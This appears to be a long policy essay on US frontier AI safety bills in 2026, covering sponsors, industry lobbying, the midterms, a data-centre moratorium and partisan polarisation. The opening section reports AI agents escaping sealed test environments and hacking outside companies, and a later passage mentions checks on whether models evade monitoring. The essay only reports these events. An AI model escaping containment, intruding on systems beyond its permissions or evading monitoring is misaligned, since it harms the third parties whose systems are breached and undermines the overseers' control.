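On 16 July, a week before the FRONTIER Act's introduction, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, OpenAI had been testing an agent built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, with safeguards deliberately switched off. The agent escaped its sealed test environment and intruded on several outside systems. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible for the break-in. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during a test that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

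Sponsors used the news immediately. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said AI oversight had been somewhere between a "fringe issue" and a "bargaining chip" only a week earlier.

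Most of the FRONTIER Act must have been written before OpenAI's admission, perhaps including the emergency powers, which seem to have been added since June. The printed text is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on 22 July, the morning after the admission. The drafters could have changed a clause or two overnight, but not invented three tiers of duties and a licensing scheme for verifiers. The incident did make the bill look urgent and gave Republicans a reason to put their names on it.

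This resembles the scandal theory described earlier, in which a focusing event helps whoever has a proposal ready. It also shows the risk that the ready proposal doesn't fit the event. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of very large AI systems after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. The FRONTIER Act lists loss of control as a reportable incident and makes no exception for tests, so it probably would have required a report.

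Another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The breach can't have influenced the July bills, and its clearest effect was on the debate in Australia. The announcements for the FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts both mention escapes from test environments, and the SAFE AI announcement also mentions hacked companies, but neither mentions Medicare. Incidents need publicity to affect politics, so mandatory incident reporting might help public attention influence policy as well as helping regulators.

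### Companies ask for rules

In September the industry itself asked for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed an AI takeover as a "hoax", while the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

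The House had one working week left before its election recess. Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, according to Saxena. Public attention was high that week, but no frontier safety law followed. Johnson controlled the floor and had given no sign of wanting a vote.

The companies did make the cause more respectable. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" and that he especially liked the suggestion of placing independent monitors inside them. Employees directly influenced one bill. Rep. Whitesides's office says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds to the July letter in which staff at the leading companies asked for ways to slow automated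 AI development.

The companies are less likely to have made the bills strict. The accord their leaders signed with Trump in September relied on voluntary measures (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have let the Commerce Department stop a dangerous model only by asking a federal judge (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue the order directly. Hashim, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could prevent stronger rules later.

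Amodei asked for much more on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his new outline included power to block unsafe models, the same kind of access for evaluators as employees have, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. By then the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act had published their own outline. Companies may ask for stricter rules partly because they can see them coming, so some of the influence probably ran from Congress to the companies.

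### What the election changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. The bills that followed differ from the earlier ones in fewer ways than one might expect.

Congress was discussing federal power to block dangerous models before the election, while Republicans controlled both chambers. The FRONTIER Act included this power in July. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft with the same power and a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators from both parties to introduce a safety bill within days. The election could have caused these proposals only if members of Congress were acting on what they expected voters to do.

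But the Senate draft would have overridden state laws. Advocacy groups objected to that trade in a letter of 16 September published by ARI (2026), citing the summer's incidents and asking for binding government standards. After the election, Trahan started revising the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on. Trahan had needed a Republican partner to advance the bill in a Republican House, and had accepted pre-emption to get one. She will need a Republican partner less from January, so the election explains this change best.

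Two stricter bills appeared within five weeks of the vote. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the bill's sponsors had a discussion draft by early December. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both bills with Trahan's revision.

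The MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model, and independent organisations would test the models. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside developers to test models before they are released or used internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable if a model took unintended actions that harmed other people.

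The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. But apart from emergency orders, most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require the least of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards.

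Sponsors can be ambitious in December 2026 because their bills have only until early January to pass and are mostly opening proposals for the next Congress. Committees have not yet questioned the bills, and companies have not yet asked for exceptions. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were also at their strongest before anyone with a veto had to decide on them.

### How much public attention did

More capable AI models led to all of these causes. They made the intrusions possible, alarmed the people building them and gave voters more to worry about. This makes it impossible to tell how strict the bills would have been if the public had paid no attention but everything else had happened anyway.

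Trahan's first draft came from a private negotiation and alarm about a model's abilities. The emergency powers appeared before the election, so the election can't have prompted them, and the Hugging Face news probably came too late to have done so either. Public attention may have helped produce the many later bills, since members wanted something to show voters. It also contributed to the election result, though probably much less than prices did, and that result helped weaken pre-emption.

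By comparison, on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would speed up federal permits and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that senators had introduced it only in September. Voters had shown that they cared about electricity bills, and the Senate acted on that concern less than a week after the election. The bill was presumably also easier to advance because the permit changes attracted companies that want to build things. Still, the vote suggests that public attention leads Congress to act on voters' specific complaints, but much less on other AI rules.

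### The votes still missing

With 56 seats, Senate Democrats will need at least four Republicans to end debate on a frontier safety bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks they can probably get them, because Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn already want action on AI. Wiblin also thinks milder measures, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, could win supermajorities, and suggests attaching others to bills that Congress has to pass.

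Democrats also have to agree among themselves on who writes the bill. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

A veto would be much harder to overcome, because Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override it. Almost every Republican senator abandoned the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, but Trump was keeping quiet about it then, whereas he has already told them what he thinks about the dangers of frontier AI.

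## Whether attention distorts what a law says

A frontier safety law is only worth passing if it does roughly what its supporters wanted. Leicht thinks public attention makes this much less likely. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. Good frontier safety policy has to be precise.
2. A near miss can be worse than having no law.
3. Once voters care about an issue, the general mood about prices, jobs and the state of the country decides what happens to it, more than the merits of the policy.
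4. Safety advocates cannot steer that mood.
5. They should therefore keep frontier safety out of the spotlight where they can.

The conclusion also depends on quiet negotiation having a decent chance of producing a good law. If it has almost none, a public campaign might be worth the risk even if everything else on the list is true. Leicht nearly concedes this when he describes raising salience as a way to increase variance, making both very good and very bad results more likely.

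### How long precision lasts

Leicht worries that heavy-handed rules rely too much on technical details that happen to be true at the time of drafting. The clearest example so far is the threshold of 10^26 training operations in SB 53, which California wrote with relatively little public attention. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (a later stage in which a model learns from rewards). A developer therefore can't get under the threshold by moving work out of the initial training run.

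The law was carefully drafted, but its threshold of 10^26 operations soon became outdated. Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025. Just over 14 months later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on how the company's models had improved, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, had used less than 10^26 operations. Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). So most of the year's Claude models were below the threshold even when measured the way the law measures them.

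"Most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter replying to backslashN guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations in training. If so, SB 53 still covers the company's strongest systems but misses the slightly weaker ones, which are more numerous and can also be very capable.

The threshold becomes less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Suppose, for illustration, that each year they need a third as much as the year before. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Lowering the threshold tenfold would then offset about two years of these gains.

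ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has asked for that change, recommending a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June 2026. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he thinks its training is more efficient than theirs. He also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face intrusion outside the rules. He may be wrong, because Anthropic cannot see OpenAI's training figures. If he is right, the intrusion might also have fallen outside the FRONTIER Act's incident reporting rules, which use the same threshold.

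Replacing computing power with a different measure is hard. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan replied twelve days later that those later stages can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capabilities index, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan would instead combine tests of finished models with checks on whether they can evade monitoring and how much of the development work AI is doing.

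Leicht is therefore right that frontier rules need exact definitions, but drafting them with little public attention did not produce one that lasted. More attention would probably not have helped, since the mistake arose because the technology changed quickly. California's legislators partly anticipated this. In their findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they acknowledge that models behind the frontier may become dangerous and need further legislation. Being able to correct the number easily later matters more than getting it right at signing.

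Quiet drafting can also go wrong because of who takes part. A California State Assembly analysis lists late changes to SB 53 that narrowed its definitions, added exemptions and gave smaller developers lighter duties. One change made certain kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm, so near misses of those kinds no longer count, even though regulators could learn from them before anyone is hurt. Nearly all of the changes made the law easier for companies to comply with, as did the removal of outside audits. Legislators may have had good reasons for some of the changes, and smaller developers arguably need lighter rules.

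Public anger and lobbying by companies both distort laws. Anger may push a law towards being too harsh, too weak or about something else entirely, and it is hard to predict which. Lobbying mostly pushes towards weaker rules.

These errors made SB 53 less useful, but hardly harmful. A disclosure law that covers half the models it should is better than none, unless it persuades people that the problem is solved. The claim that an almost-right policy can be worse than none is more plausible for stronger measures, such as halts.

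### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Leicht's main example is the bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March 2026. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it a "reasonable pause" for the safety of humanity. The Associated Press said in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (PBS, 2026) that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors.

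The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading AI data centres and stop work already under way. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it doesn't define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware, whatever the site is used for.

The halt would last until Congress passed laws that meet a long list of conditions:

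- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure they are safe and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They create union jobs, and the communities affected can refuse them.

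One of those laws would also have to expressly end the halt. It is hard to see how any law could ensure that AI displaces nobody, so the halt, read literally, might never end. In practice, a later Congress could repeal the halt without meeting any of the conditions.

The chip-export clause is just as broad. From the day the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. No country is likely to have all of those laws, and the United States would not have them either when the ban began. Britain and Japan could lose access to American AI chips along with China if officials read "comparable" strictly.

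The bill does not limit what developers do with their existing data centres, so they could keep training stronger models there and using them internally. The approval requirement would apply only to released products, and only after Congress had passed a separate law creating it.

Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who shares many of Sanders's concerns, criticised the bill in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* as a "progressive policy grab bag". She objects partly to its method, which is to slow AI by regulating buildings to limit computing power. The bill's definition would cover many ordinary cloud facilities, and AI accounted for only about a quarter of data centres' work in 2025. She also doubts that other countries would adopt American labour and environmental priorities to get chips.

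### Whether a second-best pause is worse than none

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a bill like this. He thinks it will probably fail, because populists on the left and right support it and the centre does not. Earlier causes that united the two groups, such as a cap on credit-card interest, failed. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, rejected the bill at once, refusing to "help hand the lead in AI to China" (Fortune, *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction*, 2026).

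Leicht worries more about what happens if the bill passes. To find enough votes, its sponsors would need everyone with a complaint about AI, and he expects catastrophic risk to get less priority than other concerns in that kind of coalition. Safety advocates might then get a halt without an export ban, or limits on releasing models but not on using them internally.

The sponsors would also want something to show voters before the presidential primaries, and an international treaty takes far longer than a domestic bill. Leicht expects them to pass the domestic part, claim a victory and promise to sort out the rest later.

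Leicht thinks a domestic halt alone would backfire, because money, researchers and computing power would gradually regroup in other countries, outside the reach of American voters. He considers the current situation unusually lucky, because frontier development needs enormous facilities that governments can track, several private companies compete, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A halt could lose all three advantages if even one other country were willing to host the industry.

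Leicht says the export clause does not solve this, because supply chains can move and somebody can gather up the chips already abroad. The second objection is a little unfair. The bill's ban covers re-export between foreign countries and transfers within a country, so on paper it restricts many chips that have already left the United States, though enforcing that in dozens of countries would be hard. The ban also does little about a country that learns to make its own chips, and Asterisk notes that long-lasting export controls can speed up that process.

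Pause advocates reply that the bill's drafters did address the international side, because they included an export clause. They also expect national security officials to oppose any halt that applied only to the United States, which would lead the president to veto it or negotiate a wider one. They say a pause is meant to buy time for research and diplomacy, whereas Leicht treats it as a gamble on getting a better set of AI developers. Some would welcome any slowdown in construction, even if the bill lacked important parts.

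Their deeper disagreement is over whether it matters who leads. Leicht thinks good policy should protect American leadership. Many pause advocates think nobody can control the systems developers are trying to build, so the race would end badly whoever won it.

They also find Leicht's scenario oddly specific, because it requires safety advocates to have enough influence to make a pause popular but too little to affect how Congress writes it. Pausing AI is an obvious idea that would probably spread without the advocates. Because a pause is such a large demand, they think it would succeed only if many people, including officials, had come to believe that AI might replace humanity, and those people would want an international pause.

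Leicht has answered some of these points. He accepts that he had not properly explained why a pause amounts to starting again, and now argues that investors would not wait, so the present companies would shrink, and others who now know that advanced AI is possible would look for ways to build it that are harder to detect. He finds the prediction about national security officials too convenient, because they would have to be strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years but unable or unwilling to block it. The president would be under much the same political pressure as the senators who had just voted for the law. Export controls that officials can verify also take a long time to set up, and voters who are simply angry about AI do not need them.

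Leicht agrees that a movement against AI is coming regardless. He expects that safety advocates could damage their own cause by joining the movement, but would have too little influence to change its demands.

This is a plausible account of how a minor partner fares in a coalition, and the bill's text partly supports it. Leicht expected both the export ban and the limits on internal development to be left out. The bill includes the ban and lacks the limits. But it was a first proposal that nobody had yet bargained over, so the clauses that other groups care least about are probably safer now than they would be after bargaining.

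ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* provides better evidence than was previously available on whether slowing down alone would backfire. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn from American models and copy methods that American companies have already proved, so they would have less to copy if those companies slowed down. The analysis concludes that limits on computing power or on automated AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, while longer safety testing before release would probably preserve it.

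That weakens the claim that any American slowdown without a treaty defeats itself. It offers less support for the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, because the scenarios are milder than an indefinite halt to building and mostly concern China. Leicht's worry extends to any country that would welcome the industry. Asterisk gives the example of Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 while companies continued to build in the region. American firms have since committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. However, Singapore is small and could not cut off its neighbours' supply of chips, so the United States might do better.

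A short or limited slowdown is therefore unlikely to be worse than doing nothing, but a long halt on construction could be if export controls are weak and there is no treaty.

### What happened when voters got angry

Leicht expects the outcome of a salient AI issue to depend on how easily politicians can connect AI to a complaint that voters already have, and on how strongly voters feel about that complaint. Leicht thinks that people will blame AI if unemployment rises for any reason, and that politicians will pay more attention to consumer prices than to developments in AI research.

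The campaign for a data-centre moratorium has gone much as he predicted. In February, before announcing the bill, Sanders began his defence of the idea with land, water and the cost of electricity (Office of Bernie Sanders, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*). Two weeks after the midterms, the environmental group Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference where Representative Chellie Pingree spoke about the electricity grid, dirty air and water, and the price of energy in Maine (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

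Safety has become a little less prominent even in descriptions of the bill. The Senate text would protect "the future of humanity" from unsafe AI products. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, instead uses "long-term economic and social stability" at the same point in its summary. This may be only a press officer's choice of words, and Ocasio-Cortez spoke of "existential harm" in the same release. But Leicht expects this kind of drift when a coalition's other members care more about something else.

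Anger can also stop people from discussing a narrow proposal on its merits. Joel Thayer, who runs a technology policy group, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) that since the state-law moratorium, people call any pre-emption proposal "a gift to big tech" before they have looked at its scope. This is harmful because it might be reasonable to accept a limited pre-emption of state rules on safety testing in exchange for a strong federal law.

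Other bills in 2026 contained little of substance. Some Senate Republicans promoted the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was supposed to make large data centres pay for their own electricity. Critics quoted in *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), from the partisan outlet American Journal News, pointed out that it would only require state regulators to hold hearings and consider such a rule, not adopt one. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* reports that one senator blocked a bill on data centres' energy costs because it did not go far enough.

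Popular demand can also produce a fairly measured policy, as it did in New York. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, the state paused environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. The pause will do little for frontier safety, but it is too short and limited to drive the AI industry abroad. However, the governor imposed it by executive order and so didn't have to satisfy a coalition.

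Some signs suggest that worries about catastrophe can survive alongside other complaints about AI. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a candidate for Congress described a 73-year-old watermelon grower who was discussing the price of diesel and then asked about "rogue bots" that might kill everyone. According to UA.News' *Sanders calls for US moratorium on data centers*, Representative Yassamin Ansari said after the midterms that Democrats should begin with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. These are anecdotes, and the candidate had long been interested in AI. Still, both the farmer and the representative could have complained about AI in 2026 without mentioning extinction.

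The frontier bills that members of Congress wrote that autumn are better evidence against Leicht, because they stayed detailed and mostly concerned the models themselves. The public probably directed its anger at data centres and left these bills to a few members and their staff. Leicht's argument allows for this, since he applies it to each aspect of AI separately. But this means AI can become a major public issue without the details of frontier safety becoming one, so raising the salience of AI in general may harm careful drafting less than he fears.

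Safety advocates also had some influence on Sanders, who had spoken with researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Leicht accepts that they got him interested earlier and supplied some of his language, but thinks he would have turned against AI anyway because it suited his case against large corporations. Leicht would have preferred them to work out beforehand what a democratic socialist could sensibly propose on AI and jobs. That advice would work only if outsiders can influence a populist's policies by starting early enough. This is in tension with the claim that they cannot steer, though changing one senator's proposal is much easier than changing the public mood.

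### A worked example

How much this matters depends partly on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% if no new law passes. A good law would halve it, and an empty law would leave it unchanged. A harmful law would add 3 percentage points, perhaps by driving development to places with less oversight.

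The quiet route has a 10% chance of producing a good law and otherwise produces nothing. The public route has a 40% chance of producing a law, but that law has only a 40% chance of being good. The public route's chance of producing a good law is therefore 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

A good law reduces the risk by 5 points, so on average the quiet route reduces it by 0.5 points and the public route by 0.8, before counting any harm. The public route is better as long as its average harm is below 0.3 points. If a share *h* of its laws is harmful, the average harm is 0.4 × *h* × 3 points, which reaches 0.3 when *h* is 25%. The quiet route is therefore better if more than a quarter of the laws that the public route might produce are harmful.

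The same calculation gives very different answers for people who start with different estimates of the risk:

| Risk of catastrophe without a law | Average reduction, quiet route | Average reduction, public route, before harm | Break-even share of harmful laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 points | 0.16 points | 5% |
| 10% | 0.50 points | 0.80 points | 25% |
| 20% | 1.00 point | 1.60 points | 50% |
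| 24% | 1.20 points | 1.92 points | 60% |

Someone who puts the risk at 2% should avoid the public route unless almost none of its laws would do harm. At 24%, the two routes would be equal even if every law that isn't good were harmful. The findings in the U.S. Senate bill quote Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Anyone who accepts that range could tolerate a quarter to a half of the laws being harmful. Leicht concedes the general point when he writes that people who see unbearably high odds of doom will take any progress they can get.

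The break-even point moves because, in the example, a harmful law adds 3 points to the risk whatever the starting level. If a harmful law instead made the existing risk 30% larger, the break-even share would be 25% for everyone. Which assumption is better depends on where the danger comes from. People who think the risk is low because fairly careful companies in democracies are doing the work should expect a lot of harm if the work moves elsewhere, while people who think nobody can control advanced AI should expect the move to matter less. Pessimists therefore have more reason to accept a crude law, because they should expect it to help more if it turns out well and do less harm if it turns out badly.

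The share of harmful laws also depends on what a campaign asks for. A botched halt is more likely to do harm than a botched audit requirement, which would probably have no effect. The calculation counts only catastrophe, so it omits the medical and economic benefits that a long halt would delay even if it worked as intended.

The result depends most on the quiet route's chance of success. If that were 16% instead of 10%, the two routes would be equally likely to produce a good law, and any chance of a harmful one would make the public route worse, however dangerous AI is. If it were close to zero and the risk from AI were 10%, the public route would be worse only if more than 67% of its laws were harmful. Only 60% of its laws are not good, so it would be better even if all of those were harmful.

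## Whether attention divides the parties

A frontier safety law in the next Congress will need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, and many more if the president vetoes it. If public attention makes AI safety a Democratic cause, Republicans may withhold those votes. Campaigners for a pause fear this as much as people who prefer to negotiate do.

### Opinion, trust and votes

People who warn that AI will become "politicised" can mean at least three things. The two parties' voters may polarise over AI policy. Voters may come to trust one party more than the other to handle AI, which political scientists call issue ownership. Or members of Congress may vote with their party on AI whatever their voters think.

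Any of these can happen without the others. Voters can trust Democrats more on health care while both parties' supporters want cheaper drugs. Large majorities of both parties' voters have long supported background checks on gun buyers, yet a bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate in April 2013 with only four Republicans in favour.

For frontier safety, the votes in Congress matter most. If voters polarised on AI safety, party-line votes would be very likely, because a Republican who backed a safety bill could lose a primary over it. Issue ownership, where voters trust one party more on AI, does less harm. The trusted party has a reason to keep talking about AI, and the other party has to either try to catch up or shift attention to other issues.

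### How attention could divide them

Few people have a settled view on whether the Commerce Department should license AI auditors, so most would take a cue from politicians they trust if they heard one. Party leaders seldom need a position on an issue that nobody follows, but once reporters ask about it every day, they have to take one, and their supporters learn what it is.

James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested the effect of party cues in an experiment published in 2013. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), which repeats the experiment with language models, describes the design. In the original experiment, participants read strong or weak arguments for and against a policy. Some also read which side each party took, and some of those read that the parties were far apart. Participants mostly sided with the stronger argument unless they had read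 that the parties were far apart. In that case, they followed their own party even when its argument was weak, and felt surer of their opinion. If the same holds for AI, a good case for audits could persuade Republicans only until the parties had visibly split over audits.

A president gives the most prominent cue, and it affects opponents as well as supporters. The Trump administration has made AI central to its economic policy, which GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes as a "political tightrope" for Republicans worried about the cost of living. Voters who dislike Trump may turn against AI because he likes it, and may start to trust Democrats on AI simply because they oppose him.

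Attention can also change how politicians vote without changing any voter's mind. Two members from different parties can write an obscure bill together with little political risk to either. If the subject will feature in campaign ads, each party wants to distinguish itself from the other, and the party out of power may not want to share a success with the party in power.

### FTX and the president's guests

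Company scandals such as Cambridge Analytica usually don't divide voters by party. Culpepper told Gultasli that an executive's misconduct may not surprise voters but still outrages them across the political spectrum, whereas they tend to defend a politician from their own side.

He gave two exceptions. A scandal divides people if the subject was already polarised or if the executive at its centre is a partisan figure. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed in 2022, was widely known as a large donor to Democrats. The left took the collapse as proof that cryptocurrency needed stricter rules, while the right saw it as the work of one dishonest and hypocritical man. Bankman-Fried had also given money to Republicans, so his reputation as a Democratic donor seems to have mattered more than his actual donations.

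Culpepper says Americans now divide by party over regulating cryptocurrency, even though most know little about how it works. Trump courted the industry in his 2024 campaign, and his support could have produced much the same division without FTX's collapse, so the collapse may not be the main reason.

Some prominent people in AI have partisan ties. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk have become frequent guests of Trump, at state dinners or on trips abroad, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026). If one of their companies had a safety failure, some Republicans could see criticism of it as an excuse to attack the president. Safety advocates are also open to partisan attack. Bankman-Fried was a major donor to AI safety work, and Dustin Moskovitz, who provides much of Coefficient Giving's money, has given heavily to Democrats.

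The industry's election spending is harder to link to one party. GZERO Media reports that Leading the Future set out to oppose candidates in both parties who favour regulation.

### The climate comparison

Climate change is the case that worries advocates most. According to Culpepper, it was among the least polarised issues in the United States in the early 1990s and among the most polarised by 2015. Politicians divided too. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, campaigned for a cap on carbon emissions, and eight House Republicans voted for one in 2009. In 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's largest climate law, passed with no Republican votes in either chamber.

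*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, gives two main reasons for the partisan split over climate. First, carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened particular industries, which spent decades and billions of dollars presenting climate as a left-wing hobby. Second, the remedies resembled things the left already wanted, such as regulation and international agreements. The essay adds that activists deepened the split by taking positions on every other cause, which confirmed sceptics' suspicion that climate was part of a package.

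Public attention is not itself one of these reasons. Oil companies would have fought a carbon tax even if no voter had heard of it. But attention probably made the split worse, because once voters cared, the companies had a reason to win half of them over.

Frontier safety has some of the same weaknesses, since its remedies include regulation and treaties and would cost rich companies money. But its warnings are harder to dismiss as left-wing, because some come from the companies that the rules would restrict. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, points out that many people who build AI say openly that it is dangerous, while for much of the climate movement's history few people in the fossil fuel industry admitted there was a problem.

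The 2023 essay is much more hopeful, based on climate policy. It attributes the size of the Inflation Reduction Act to decades of work on making climate a prominent issue, and the quality of the law's details to organisations that had spent years developing policies and getting to know politicians. On this account, polarisation did not prevent Congress from passing a very large climate law.

But a law passed by one party is easy for the other to undo. In 2025 Republicans ended many of the Act's clean-energy tax credits early. Democrats had been able to pass the Act without 60 Senate votes because it was mostly taxes and spending, which qualified it as a budget bill. A law on audits or licensing would rarely qualify, so polarisation would do more damage to frontier safety legislation than it did to climate legislation.

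### What the two parties' voters think of AI

Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI in 2025. A Pew survey, also reported by GZERO Media, found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. In a YouGov/Economist survey from April 2026, reported in FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, the same share of each party's supporters, 26%, said they used AI regularly.

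The parties differ more over data centres. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed building one in their community.

The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show that the partisan gap grew from 1 point to 24. Democrats may object more to data centres because they care more about the environment, which was the most common reason people gave for objecting. Trump's support for data centres may also have softened some Republicans' opposition. Most Republicans were still on the same side as most Democrats, so the gap isn't polarisation in the sense used here.

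The reporter Clara Ence Morse told PBS News that Republicans and Democrats had not yet developed distinct party positions on AI. She said that how liberal a politician is does not predict their position on AI, though it would on abortion.

### Why voters worried about AI chose Democrats

The midterms looked more partisan. Voters who called AI crucial to their vote backed Democrats by about two to one, although 43% trusted neither party on AI. The gap could reflect polarisation, Democratic ownership of the issue, or general unhappiness that led people to name every grievance they were offered.

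Polarisation fits the evidence worst. It would require Republican voters to have moved towards the industry, but CBS News found that most of them opposed a local data centre even as they voted for Republican candidates. According to ABC News, 93% of Republicans and 98% of Democrats voted for their own party's House candidates. National Memo's *Poll* (2026) puts the share of Republican voters who chose a Democrat at about 6%, against 5% in 2024. If AI moved votes at all, it probably did so mostly among independents, or by affecting who turned out.

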